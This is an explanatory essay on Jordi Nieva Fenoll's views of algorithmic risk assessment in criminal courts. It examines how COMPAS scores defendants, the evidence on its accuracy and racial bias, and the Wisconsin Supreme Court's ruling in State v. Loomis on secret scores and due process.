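# Jordi Nieva Fenoll on algorithmic risk assessment, pretrial detention and the Loomis case

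## How judges assess risk before trial, and why Nieva Fenoll thought software might help

Algorithmic risk assessment uses a questionnaire or computer program to estimate the likelihood of a person's future conduct from facts about them. Criminal courts seek such estimates before trial, when a judge decides whether an accused person should wait in custody, at sentencing, and when a prisoner applies for leave or parole. Courts in some US states consult commercial tools, of which COMPAS is the best known. In State v. Loomis (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let a sentencing judge take a COMPAS score into account. According to Gimeno Beviá's *Instrumentos actuales de policía y justicia predictiva en el proceso penal español* (2023), Spain has limited experience with predictive software in policing and the courts.

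Jordi Nieva Fenoll, professor of procedural law at the University of Barcelona, has written about these tools since 2018. He sets out his view mainly in a short book, *Inteligencia artificial y proceso judicial* ("Artificial intelligence and the judicial process", 2018), whose third chapter is about risk before judgment. In 2022 he published two articles under the hyphenated name Nieva-Fenoll. *Inteligencia artificial y proceso judicial*, which has the same title as the book, is about why the technology had advanced so slowly in the courts. *Technology and fundamental rights in the judicial process* is about its effect on the rights of the parties. He published another article on the subject in April 2023, which was reprinted in 2024.

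### What the judge has to find

A precautionary measure is an order that a court makes before judgment to protect the proceedings or their outcome, such as freezing a debtor's bank account in a civil case or sending a suspect to prison to await trial. In a criminal case, the judge must find good grounds for believing that the suspect committed the offence. The judge must also find a future danger that the measure is meant to avert, which lawyers call the periculum.

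Article 503 of Spain's criminal procedure law governs pretrial detention (*prisión provisional*). *Inteligencia artificial y tutela cautelar* (Neira Pena, 2021) sets out its requirements as they stood that year. Mere suspicion does not meet the first requirement, because the judge must also see nothing that would excuse the accused or extinguish liability. Neira Pena reports that Nieva Fenoll sets a higher standard in his book, a provisional judgment close to certainty of guilt. The judge must then find that the accused is likely to flee, destroy evidence, reoffend or harm the victim.

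Nieva Fenoll distinguishes four dangers in the book. One, non-payment or the hiding of assets, belongs to civil cases. The other three are destruction of evidence, reoffending and flight. He spends about nine pages on reoffending and barely one on destruction of evidence.

An invented defendant shows how the three criminal questions differ. Rui, a 34-year-old Portuguese electrician, has lived in Lleida for six years with his partner and their daughter. He has a steady job, some savings, a drinking problem and one old conviction for theft. The police have arrested him for burgling a warehouse at night with another man. They have not found the other man or the stolen copper.

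The law gives the most guidance on the risk of flight. The judge must weigh together the nature of the offence, the likely sentence, the accused's family, work and financial situation, and how soon the trial will start. *Inteligencia Artificial y la prueba del periculum libertatis* (Pérez Chávez, 2021), an undergraduate thesis that Nieva Fenoll supervised, adds factors from the case law, including earlier disobedience to a court, a previous escape attempt, and membership of a criminal organisation that could help the accused flee. The Constitutional Court has held that the type of offence and the likely sentence may be enough to justify detention at the outset, but that a judge who prolongs it must consider the particular prisoner and case.

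Rui's daughter and his job count in favor of release. His savings are harder to interpret. Neira Pena reports Nieva Fenoll's remark that money can help a defendant arrange an efficient escape or make him unwilling to leave his property behind. The approach of the trial is also ambiguous, because the case against Rui may have strengthened or collapsed by then.

Pérez Chávez suggests entering these criteria as parameters and letting an algorithm learn from past cases how much weight each one carried. But a program built that way would learn what judges believed about flight rather than who fled. Training it on records of who fled would also be a problem, because defendants in custody have no chance to abscond and the records therefore cover only people whom judges chose to release.

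To assess the risk of evidence tampering, the judge asks whether Rui, once free, would move the copper, warn his accomplice or pressure the night watchman. Under the statute, the judge considers his ability to reach the evidence or to influence other suspects, witnesses and experts. The danger must be well-founded and specific, and detention on this ground is limited to six months. The danger also decreases as the police secure the evidence they need. Software has little to learn from here because, as Pérez Chávez notes, citing the book, there are few precedents. Neira Pena thinks a program might estimate fairly well whether a suspect is able to tamper with evidence, but she doubts it could interpret the circumstances as a judge would to decide whether he is disposed to do so.

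Most of the tools assess the risk of reoffending, but the legal question is narrow. The European Court of Human Rights accepts detention to prevent a concrete and specific offence, but not as a general policy against people the authorities consider dangerous by inclination. According to Neira Pena, Spanish courts therefore look for an offence of the same kind as the one charged, some seriousness in both, and a real possibility that this person would repeat it. Rui's theft conviction and his drinking are typical questionnaire items, but the judge could not tell from a general reoffending score whether he is likely to break into another warehouse before his trial.

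A Spanish case shows the harm a wrong forecast can do at this stage. Spain's police use VioGén, a system with five levels, from "not appreciated" to "extreme", for grading the danger to women who report violence by a partner. In 2016 Stefany González Escarramán asked for a protection order against her husband. VioGén returned the lowest grade, the judge refused the order the same day, and her husband later killed her. In 2020 a Spanish court, the Audiencia Nacional, held the state liable. Pérez Chávez blames the police, the prosecutor and the judge for following the grade when other information in the case pointed to a greater danger.

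### Why he thinks judges do this badly

Nieva Fenoll's criticism of judges starts with the claim that predicting a litigant's tendencies can scarcely be called legal study, and that judges are usually unprepared for it. Onfray Vivanco (2019) quotes him on this in *Recesiones bibliográficas*, a review of the book.

Judges rely on whatever information they have. Nieva Fenoll lists the criminal record, the person's behaviour in the courtroom or on arrest, and even remnants of the theories of Cesare Lombroso, the nineteenth-century Italian criminologist who thought that born criminals had recognisable physical features. He calls the resulting opinions rather amateurish. One of his examples is a 2014 order from an investigating court in Santiago de Compostela, which recorded that a suspect had stayed calm while officers searched the entrance and stairs of a house, but broke down as they headed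 for the room where the crime had supposedly taken place. He finds the passage hair-raising. However, it concerns the suspect's guilt rather than future behaviour, so it is a better example of judges reading demeanour than of bad forecasting.

Nieva-Fenoll thinks the written reasons are no better. Judges already sort cases into types and paste in prepared passages. His model case, which he calls "somewhat frightening", is pretrial detention, with its "usually repetitive motivation". He writes in the book, in a line Onfray Vivanco quotes, that a judge today is often "much more mechanical than a machine". Lack of time is part of the explanation. Pérez Chávez, drawing on his textbook, points out that the law gives judges very little time to estimate all these dangers, so detention orders often lack proper reasons.

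### The shortcuts

Nieva Fenoll explains the mechanical judge using the work of psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman on heuristics, the mental shortcuts people use to estimate probabilities without calculating them. According to Onfray Vivanco's summary, he describes a heuristic as a general guideline for reaching a decision and a fairly intuitive sort of statistical calculation. Judges depend on heuristics more when their caseloads are heavier. Nieva Fenoll discusses four of them in the book.

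Representativeness means judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles a familiar type. A judge who pictures a defendant who absconds as a foreigner with no ties will think Rui partly fits, despite his six years in Lleida. Of these shortcuts, this is the one that judges are best documented as using in detention decisions. Neira Pena cites many Spanish and foreign writers who report that judges systematically overestimate the flight risk of foreigners. According to a 2006 European Union proposal that she also cites, suspects from other member states are sometimes held in custody when a resident would only have had to report to the police.

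The availability heuristic leads people to think that whatever comes to mind most easily is most probable. Pérez Chávez imagines a judge who releases a defendant, sees him flee, and is then more willing to detain the next one, although the two cases are unrelated.

Anchoring is the tendency to form an early idea of a case and then interpret later facts to fit it. At a detention hearing, that idea often comes from the prosecutor, because there is little evidence yet and the most readily available arguments are those of the party asking for custody. Neira Pena takes this point from Pere Simón Castellano, whose 2021 book proposes software as the alternative to judges' intuitive shortcuts. For example, a judge who has already accepted that Rui will flee would see his savings as money for the journey.

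The last shortcut is affect, in which a judge relies on a feeling instead of estimating the risk. In another example from Pérez Chávez, a judge may fear a black defendant from a district with a bad reputation and mistake that fear for a high risk of reoffending. Affect was not one of Tversky and Kahneman's original three heuristics, and owes more to later work by Paul Slovic, Melissa Finucane and colleagues. It is also the shortcut jurists are least sure they want to remove. Neira Pena asks whether a decision without empathy would be an improvement, and Nieva Fenoll counts emotion among the things that let a judge do justice in the particular case.

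It is uncertain how far this describes Spanish detention hearings. The psychology is well established in general, but except for the work on foreigners, its application to courtrooms is mostly inferred from laboratory studies. Nieva-Fenoll complained in 2022 about the lack of field studies of court decisions.

### What statistics seemed to offer

If judges already make a rough statistical calculation from a handful of remembered cases, a proper calculation from thousands of recorded cases is an obvious thing to try. On Nieva Fenoll's account, little specifically legal skill would be lost, since judges were not using any. Onfray Vivanco reports that Nieva Fenoll hoped artificial intelligence would help uncover and overcome the most common errors in human thinking. Four years later, Nieva Fenoll was still comparing judges to the doctors of an earlier age. He argued that medicine stopped relying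 on the "clinical eye" once it had diagnostic tests grounded in experience, and that the courts urgently needed to do the same.

Some evidence suggested that software could help. Neira Pena cites a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, covering 1.36 million pretrial detainees, in which a program predicted flight and reoffending better than human judges did.

Nieva Fenoll already had reservations in 2018. He wrote in the book that risk does not depend directly or exclusively on statistical variables, and he devoted one section to how little statistics help when they are used badly. He also thought a person is more likely than a machine to correct confirmation bias, the habit of noticing only what supports one's existing beliefs.

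The statistics he had in mind were not new. Nieva-Fenoll contrasts the amateur profiling of judges with the work of personality psychologists, who over the years had assembled dozens of criteria and applied them in interviews with large numbers of people in the criminal process. Among the better predictors he names abuse of alcohol or drugs, level of attention, capacity for commitment, violence in prison as the disciplinary file records it, and the ability to make friends. He stresses that analyses pooling many studies found these criteria to predict well in combination, not one by one. On that view Rui's drinking alone would tell a judge rather little. (For this list he refers the reader to the manual for COMPAS, so his picture of what psychologists measure comes partly from the maker of the tool he attacks.)

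He is much more troubled by other criteria, including education, place of residence, the number of recent house moves, political opinions about certain crimes, and even race. He also objects to how researchers develop these lists. They look for traits that recur among people whom courts have found guilty and use the frequencies to give each criterion more or less weight, so any wrongful convictions distort the criteria.

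Psychologists developed these instruments mainly to advise on prison leave and parole. Cueto describes how the Catalan prison system also uses RisCanvi, one of the tools Nieva Fenoll considers less controversial, to assess inmates. A parole board has a conviction and a prison file to rely on, but the judge deciding on Rui's detention has neither. Neira Pena quotes a passage of the book in which Nieva Fenoll says that estimating whether a convicted person will reoffend is quite different from doing so with someone not yet tried, "that is, with an innocent person".

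Part of this difficulty is technical, and a developer could reduce it by building a tool from the records of released defendants instead of those of prisoners. The legal part would remain, because although the judge can use Rui's old theft in a forecast as an established fact, the warehouse burglary is still only an accusation, and predicting that he will "reoffend" means treating the burglary as proved.

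## How COMPAS scores a person, and what is known of its errors and bias

COMPAS is Nieva Fenoll's main example of statistics used badly. He wrote in 2022 that its algorithm takes 137 criteria into account, including the most controversial ones, and that nobody really knows how it evaluates them. In his English article of the same year, he names place of origin, social environment and political opinions among the variables. The questionnaire does have 137 items, but most of them are not used to calculate the scores for reoffending.

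### From questionnaire to score

An official fills in the form using the criminal record, an interview and the person's own answers. The software groups the answers into scales. According to Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), which Nieva Fenoll cites for his figure, most of these are needs scales, which describe problems such as debt, unstable housing or boredom and help a probation officer plan supervision. Separate risk scales predict general reoffending, violent reoffending and misconduct before trial.

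Northpointe prints the formula for the violent scale, with the letter w in place of every weight:

violent risk = −(w × age) − (w × age at first arrest) + (w × history of violence) + (w × educational and work problems) + (w × history of non-compliance)

The company keeps the weights secret, but age evidently has a large one. The guide describes a man of 51 with five earlier arrests for violence or weapons, the first at 33, who scores 3 out of 10. If he were 25 and his first arrest had come at 16, he would score 8.

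Neither reoffending scale counts the current charge, so the warehouse burglary would not raise Rui's score. His old theft and his drinking could raise it on the general scale. Earlier arrests count too, even those that never led to a conviction.

In the guide's summary table, the general scale has 25 items and the violent scale 28. Rudin, Wang and Coker tried to reconstruct both scales from public records in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018). In a later exchange with the company, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), they wrote that the violent scale uses up to 26 of the 137 variables. The scale's two age inputs probably explain the difference from 28. Northpointe, since renamed equivant, gives a much lower figure in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, where it insists on "six inputs only", presumably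 counting each scale as a single input. On any of these counts, Nieva Fenoll's figure of 137 is at least four times too high.

The violent recidivism formula does not include race, and neither does the guide's list of factors for the general recidivism scale. Social environment and "criminal thinking" are needs scales. The "criminal thinking" scale, which may be what he means by political opinions, asks people whether they agree, for example, that a hungry person has a right to steal. His complaint still has some force, because when an official prints the full set of bar charts, the reader sees the needs scales too.

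The weighted sum means little by itself, so the software compares it with the scores of a reference population, called the norm group, and reports which tenth it falls into. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. On the general scale, with the composite norm group, a raw score of 0.1 becomes a 7 and a raw score of 0.3 becomes an 8. An 8 means that the person scored higher than about 70% of the norm group, not that they have an 80% chance of reoffending. An agency can choose among eight norm groups, divided by sex and by setting (prison or parole, jail, probation, or all combined), so the same answers could make someone medium risk in one place and high risk in another.

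### The pretrial scale

The pretrial scale, which is the relevant one for a detention hearing, predicts failure to appear in court and new felony arrests. According to Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019), Northpointe developed it using data on 2,831 released felony defendants in Kent County, Michigan.

The scale combines the risks of flight and reoffending into one number. Missing a hearing is also a poor measure of flight. Defendants often miss court because of work, childcare or scheduling, according to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

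Courts do not always use the right scale. Rudin and colleagues report that officials in Broward County, Florida, the source of nearly all the well-known COMPAS data, used the parole score to make pretrial release decisions.

Clerical mistakes are another source of error. In the Broward data, Rudin and colleagues found a man who had the lowest possible score, 1, despite a record of cocaine trafficking and aggravated battery of a pregnant woman. They suspect that some of his inputs were wrong or missing, but cannot check. If officials got 1% of entries wrong at random, about three forms in four would contain a mistake, and about one in four would contain one among the 26 items used for the violent score.

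### Whether people predict as well

Nieva-Fenoll makes three criticisms of COMPAS. First, he writes that several studies have shown it to be no more accurate than a human being. His footnote lists four news stories from 17 and 18 January 2018, all about the same experiment.

In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College compared COMPAS's predictions with those of people recruited online. They wrote short descriptions of 1,000 Broward defendants, giving each person's sex, age, charge and previous convictions. They paid 400 people to read 50 descriptions each and predict who would be arrested again within two years. A typical participant was right about 63% of the time, and COMPAS about 65%. When Dressel and Farid pooled the votes of the 20 people who had judged each defendant, accuracy rose to 67%. A formula that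 used only age and the number of previous convictions did equally well.

COMPAS narrowly beat the individuals and tied with the groups, as the subtitle of *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* states. The distinction matters because a single judge usually decides on detention. equivant objected that Dressel and Farid had probably tested their two-question formula on the data used to build it, but they had held back a fifth of the data for testing.

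Zhiyuan Lin, Jongbin Jung, Sharad Goel and Jennifer Skeem repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and got nearly the same result under the original conditions. Dressel and Farid had told participants after each answer whether they were right, feedback that judges rarely get. When Lin and colleagues removed it, people did much worse than the algorithms. People also did worse when the descriptions contained more information, which made them more like a court file. The algorithms outperformed people on all three additional datasets.

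None of these participants was a judge, so neither experiment settles how COMPAS compares with one. Nieva Fenoll overstates the charge, but a narrower criticism still holds, that COMPAS predicts no better than a formula a judge could work out on paper. Northpointe's own figures are modest. The studies in the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* report AUCs from 0.65 to 0.74. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

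### The dispute over racial bias

Nieva Fenoll also calls COMPAS "indudablemente racista" (undoubtedly racist), citing the American news organisation ProPublica. For ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016), reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, and checked who faced new charges within two years. They counted any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending.

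COMPAS had flagged 45% of the black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 23% of the white defendants who did not. It had given low scores to 48% of white reoffenders and 28% of black reoffenders.

Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. Its main argument is predictive parity, meaning that a given score indicates roughly the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the person's race. Among the defendants COMPAS had flagged, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

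Both sets of figures come from the same data and are compatible. Suppose a tool assesses two groups of 1,000 people each, and 500 people in group A and 300 in group B reoffend. In each group, the tool flags 60% of those who reoffend, and 60% of those it flags reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 300 |
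| Flagged but did not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| Everyone who did not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | about 17% |

The tool treats the two groups identically by Northpointe's standard, yet a harmless person in group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that this follows from an identity:

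false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

Here p is the share of the group who reoffend, v the share of flagged people who reoffend, and c the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags. If v and c are the same for both groups but p differs, the false positive rates must differ too, unless everyone flagged reoffends. In the example, a developer could equalise the false positive rates by flagging 280 people in group B who would not reoffend, instead of 120. Then only 39% of those flagged in group B would reoffend, so a judge would be wrong to read the flag the same way for both groups.

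Choosing between predictive parity and the false positive rate is a legal and moral question. Predictive parity helps a judge interpret a score. The false positive rate concerns defendants who would not have reoffended, and the presumption of innocence exists partly to protect them. Nieva Fenoll could have argued for ProPublica's measure on that ground, but he does not discuss the choice.

ProPublica also ran a regression, a statistical method for separating the influence of several factors, and reported that black defendants received higher scores even after it allowed for age, sex, criminal history and later offending. Rudin and colleagues reject this argument because ProPublica assumed that the score falls in a straight line with age, while the reconstruction suggests a curve. Black defendants in Broward were younger on average, so an error about age could look like an effect of race.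 After allowing for age and criminal history, Rudin and colleagues found that the score depended at most weakly on race. They also found that a model using age alone was as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's error rates.

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp concluded in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that ProPublica had failed to show any racial bias in COMPAS. In 2019 the economist Matias Barenstein found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its data, which raised the two-year recidivism rate from about 36% to 45%. Correcting this hardly changes the false positive rates, so the racial disparity remains. That disparity is a serious objection to detaining people on these scores, but it does not make the tool "undoubtedly" racist.

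### Whether the makers wanted it

Nieva Fenoll's last and gravest charge is that the makers may not even have wished to avoid a racist result, and that they seem to have drawn up profiles of a target population to act on deliberately. He cites an October 2016 *Washington Post* article by Sam Corbett-Davies, Emma Pierson, Avi Feller and Sharad Goel, whose headline ends "It's actually not that clear". The article explains the conflict between the two measures and is more cautious than ProPublica. It does criticise Northpointe's secrecy, because outsiders cannot fully assess whether the algorithm is unfair, but it adds "however inadvertently", which is close to the opposite of deliberate targeting.

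No document or testimony in the dispute shows that COMPAS was designed to discriminate, but there is evidence that the company knew some items could correlate with race and accepted this. Tim Brennan, who helped create COMPAS, told ProPublica that it was difficult to build a score without such items, which include poverty and joblessness, and that leaving them out reduces accuracy. Equivant's *Continuing the Conversation On Bias* denies that race is a path to crime, but concedes that systemic factors can make it look like one. Chicago Policy Review's *The Dubious Nature of “Race Blind” Predictive Algorithms in the Courtroom* quotes the economists Crystal Yang and Will Dobbie, who think almost every input is likely to be correlated with race in the United States.

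### The feedback argument

A better argument in the same article is that a tool which marks certain groups as dangerous will encourage more convictions of their members. Those convictions enter the database, the tool learns from them, and it marks the same groups more strongly. Nieva-Fenoll compares this to a more radical form of human confirmation bias.

COMPAS does not retrain itself in this way. Northpointe's researchers estimated the weights from past cases, and the software applies them until someone revises the software. People also update the norm groups manually. In a draft report called *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, Wisconsin officials considered which reference population to use, based on about 21,000 assessments from 2012 and 2013. A new norm group changes the cut-off points between scores but not the weights.

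A slower version of the loop is still possible, and it starts with arrests, earlier than he thinks. Northpointe built the pretrial scale to predict arrests, and most of its validation studies also used arrests, though two large ones in Michigan used convictions. The company has told Rudin and colleagues that it computes the criminal-history inputs from arrests as well. If the police patrol one district more heavily, its residents will be arrested more often, score higher next time, and look riskier in the data used for the next revision, even if no court convicts them. Detention partly offsets this, because a person in custody has little opportunity to be arrested again.

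The law professor Sandra Mayson argues that the problem is prediction itself, because every forecast projects past inequality into the future. A judge who reads a criminal record does the same without software. Replacing COMPAS with unaided judges would therefore not solve the problem, although a published formula would make it easier to detect.

Nieva-Fenoll connects the feedback problem to a broader claim that artificial intelligence had stalled because it relies only on past data and cannot surpass itself. He published that claim in May 2022, and AI's progress since then has plainly made it outdated. The feedback argument does not depend on that claim, because COMPAS is a weighted sum of a few scales, and better AI elsewhere does not correct the arrest records behind them.

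### Whether scores change judges' decisions

Errors and bias in risk scores matter only if judges act on the scores. The best test so far of whether they do is a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which used a different tool, the Public Safety Assessment. That tool uses nine factors, mostly criminal history, and needs no interview. Its weights are public. At first hearings, judges received either the assessment with the usual file or the file alone, at random.

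Kosuke Imai, James Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 early cases in *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (2023). Giving judges an algorithmic risk assessment had little overall effect on their decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. It may have made judges more lenient with women and stricter with men it rated as risky, and it had little effect on racial differences.

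Eli Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues returned to the trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025). They asked whether judges had required cash bail from the people who would otherwise have missed court or been arrested again, and not from others. The tool's recommendations did not make the judges' decisions significantly more accurate. Following the recommendations automatically would have led to worse decisions than the judges made, mainly because bail would have been imposed on people who did not need it.

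The second finding conflicts with other American evidence. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its bail recommendations, while the other 10% did better. The two studies differ in place, tool and method, and Dane County is only one county, so a Spanish court could not assume that either result would hold for it. But the Dane County trial weakens Nieva-Fenoll's fear that whoever writes the algorithm will in effect write the judgment, because the judges there mostly decided as they would have done without the algorithm.

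## State v. Loomis: can a defendant contest a secret score?

Unlike the tool in the Dane County trial, COMPAS does not have public weights. In another Wisconsin county, a defendant, Eric Loomis, objected that a judge had sentenced him with the help of a COMPAS score he could not check. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley wrote the main opinion in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Two other justices wrote concurrences, and nobody dissented.

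### The plea and the sentence

Prosecutors charged Loomis in 2013 over a drive-by shooting in La Crosse, according to MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016). They said he was the driver and brought five counts, including recklessly endangering safety and possessing a firearm as a felon. Loomis denied any part in the shooting and said he had only driven the car afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious counts, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent.

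The prosecution dropped the other three counts but had them "read in". In Wisconsin this means the judge may still count them towards a higher sentence, up to the maximum for the offences the defendant admitted.

Judge Scott Horne ordered a presentence report, which had a COMPAS assessment attached. Loomis scored high on all three risk scales: pretrial, general and violent. The report warned that the scores were not meant for deciding how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender should go to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless told Horne that they were "factors in determining the appropriate sentence".

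Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history (including his record under supervision) and the risk tools. He also gave weight to the shooting, because he found the prosecution's version more consistent with the facts. The two consecutive sentences totaled eleven years, six in confinement and five under supervision, out of a maximum of seventeen and a half.

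Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that a court does not know how COMPAS compares a person with the reference population, or even whether that population comes from Wisconsin, New York or California. Judge Horne refused the request, saying he had used the score only to corroborate his other findings and would have imposed the same sentence without it. The Supreme Court relied heavily on that assurance, although nobody can test it and a judge whose own sentence has been challenged is hardly neutral.

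### Three due process arguments

Due process entitles a defendant to a sentence that rests on accurate information. Loomis cited Gardner v. Florida (1977), in which the US Supreme Court set aside a death sentence because the judge had relied partly on a report that the defence had not seen. Loomis said he was in much the same position. He could look at the bar charts but could not refute them, because Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret.

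Bradley called the analogy "imperfect". Loomis and the judge had the same copy of the assessment. It listed 21 questions about his criminal history with the recorded answers, including twelve earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. He could correct any wrong answer and use other facts to argue that the scores were misleading. Bradley did not mention whether he had also seen the answers on criminal associates and drug use, which she said count towards the scores to a limited extent.

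Bradley cited conflicting research on whether the scores were accurate. A New York study had found the recidivism scale satisfactory. A 2007 report for California's prison system had found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there, while a 2010 study for the same system was more favourable, except about the violence scale. Nobody had completed a validation study in Wisconsin. She wrote in a footnote that the court was not in a position to assess the reliability of any of this research.

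Loomis's second argument was that a score drawn from group statistics denied him an individual sentence. Northpointe's own guide supported him, since it describes risk assessment as predicting group behaviour. So did the Department of Corrections, which tells its staff that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failure under supervision will score medium or high for violence, even with no violent offence on record. Bradley agreed that a sentence determined by such a score could raise due process problems. But she thought the score was useful as one factor among several, because more information helps a judge fit the sentence to the person. The department expects its staff to disagree with the tool's result in about 10% of cases, and she expected judges to use similar discretion.

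The harm from secrecy was most visible in the third argument, which concerned gender, because the parties could not agree on how COMPAS uses a defendant's sex. Loomis argued that it counted being male as a risk factor. The state said that the program asked men and women the same questions and then compared each person with a norm group of their own sex. Counting being male as a risk factor would raise Loomis's score, but comparing him with other men would probably lower it, because men reoffend more on average and he would be ranked among higher-scoring people. Northpointe's guide describes separate norm groups for each sex, which fits the state's account better.

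The court rejected Loomis's objection about gender without establishing how COMPAS uses it. Bradley held that taking account of gender makes the prediction more accurate, however the program does it, and that Loomis had not proved that Horne actually relied on gender. She also noted that he had brought no claim under the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, the usual basis for challenging a rule that treats the sexes differently.

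### What a judge may do with a score

The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a COMPAS score when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, assessing whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, and setting the conditions of supervision. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely, and the judge must name other factors that independently support the sentence.

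These distinctions are hard to maintain in practice. Horne was choosing between probation and prison, so a finding that Loomis was too dangerous for the community was also a reason to imprison him. Bradley allows a judge to consult the score when assessing that danger, but not when deciding whether to imprison.

She also required every presentence report that contains a COMPAS assessment to include a written warning with five cautions. The warning must tell the judge that the maker has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores, and that the scores can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual. It must also state that studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk, that the tool compares defendants with a national sample and nobody has validated it for Wisconsin, and that its developers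 intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole. Horne had none of these cautions when he sentenced Loomis, but the court upheld the sentence because, in its view, he had given the score little or no weight.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately because she thought the main opinion did not clearly distinguish between a judge's "consider"ing COMPAS, which is allowed, and "rely"ing on it, which would violate due process. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. She also wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides at oral argument how COMPAS works and got few answers. The court "needed all the help it could get," she wrote, but it had refused, without explanation, Northpointe's offer to file a brief on the subject.

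In June 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal. The refusal set no precedent, so the Wisconsin ruling does not bind courts in other states. Unlike the Wisconsin court, Idaho's legislature restricted secrecy in pretrial tools in 2019. Its statute opens the data and records behind the tools to public inspection, lets defendants review the calculation of their own scores, and bars the tools' makers from using trade secrecy to block disclosure in court.

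### Who writes the judgment

In his 2018 book, Nieva Fenoll summarises the holding in a sentence that Onfray Vivanco quotes. He writes that using COMPAS is proper and does not affect the right of defence as long as the court considers it together with other evidence, as one more "elemento de convicción" (element in forming its conviction). This summary captures the core of the ruling but omits its prohibitions. The phrase also suggests that the court was weighing evidence of guilt, but Horne was not using COMPAS for that purpose.

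By 2022 Nieva Fenoll was more interested in who had made the score. He warns that whoever writes the algorithm in effect writes the judgment, and adds in a footnote that Loomis "somehow left aside" this problem. The law protects judges against pressure from governments, the press and their own sympathies, but it has no such guarantees for programmers, still less for the executive branch that hires them. In his Spanish article of the same year, he warns of a shift from the justice of judges to the justice of programmers and whoever influences them, which he calls democratically inadmissible.

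The facts of Loomis support this argument more than he points out. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections, part of the executive, chose COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012, and Horne received the score with the presentence report. A private company had set the weights. Bradley did not discuss independence, but Loomis had not raised it.

In *Inteligencia artificial y justicia*, Nieva Fenoll (2024) proposes that the people who build software for the courts should have the same guarantees of independence and objectivity as judges. He thinks that when a private firm builds the tool, controlling the "black box" will be extremely difficult however many observers the state appoints, because those observers are outsiders. He therefore proposes that the state build the tools itself.

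This remedy is demanding, and courts do not require it of other experts. Forensic chemists and psychologists influence judgments every day without a judge's tenure, but the defence can question them. A lawyer can ask a psychologist why she gave so much weight to a client's age, and can call another psychologist to disagree. The lack of independence matters much more when the method is also secret, as it was for Loomis. His lawyer could call Thompson, but Thompson did not have the weights either. Nor could Loomis use the Daubert test, by which US courts screen scientific evidence at trial, because Wisconsin's rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing.

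Nieva-Fenoll also worries about the US Supreme Court. In the Spanish article he wrote that COMPAS had not yet attracted the court's attention, "though not for lack of opportunity", and that this might be for the best. He feared that the court, depending on its membership, might endorse an authoritarianism and arbitrariness incompatible with democracy. He was thinking of how it had narrowed the rule that excludes illegally obtained evidence. The court's refusal to hear Loomis in 2017 does not support his fear, since it neither approved nor condemned the tool.

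### Whether seeing the answers is enough

The case for disclosure starts from Nieva-Fenoll's definition of the right of defence, which includes making allegations, presenting evidence, contradicting the other side, receiving reasons and appealing. He considers a defence that lacks any of these meaningless. A defendant who does not know how a program reached its result can hardly contradict it. Intellectual property is a weak objection to disclosure, because it protects a company from competitors and the defendant is not one. A judge could order the company to show the weights to the defence alone, in confidence. That would help one defendant, but outside researchers could test the formula for everyone only if it were published.

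Bradley replied that Loomis could check his answers. Suppose a defendant does this and finds that an official recorded twelve arrests when he has had only seven. His raw score on the general scale is 0.3, which is an 8, or high risk, against the composite norm group. If each arrest adds 0.04, his correct raw score is 0.1, which is a 7, or medium risk. If each arrest adds only 0.004, correcting the mistake barely changes the raw score. He can prove the error from the list of answers, but without knowing how much each arrest adds, he cannot tell whether it changed his risk level.

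An official can fix a clerical mistake by correcting the form and running the program again, which is simpler than publishing the formula. But that does not help a defendant who accepts every answer on the form and objects to the formula itself. He may think that it gives too much weight to arrests, many of which led to no conviction, or that it unfairly raises his score because he is 22. He needs to know the weights to argue either point. Bradley's answer therefore covers only mistakes about the defendant.

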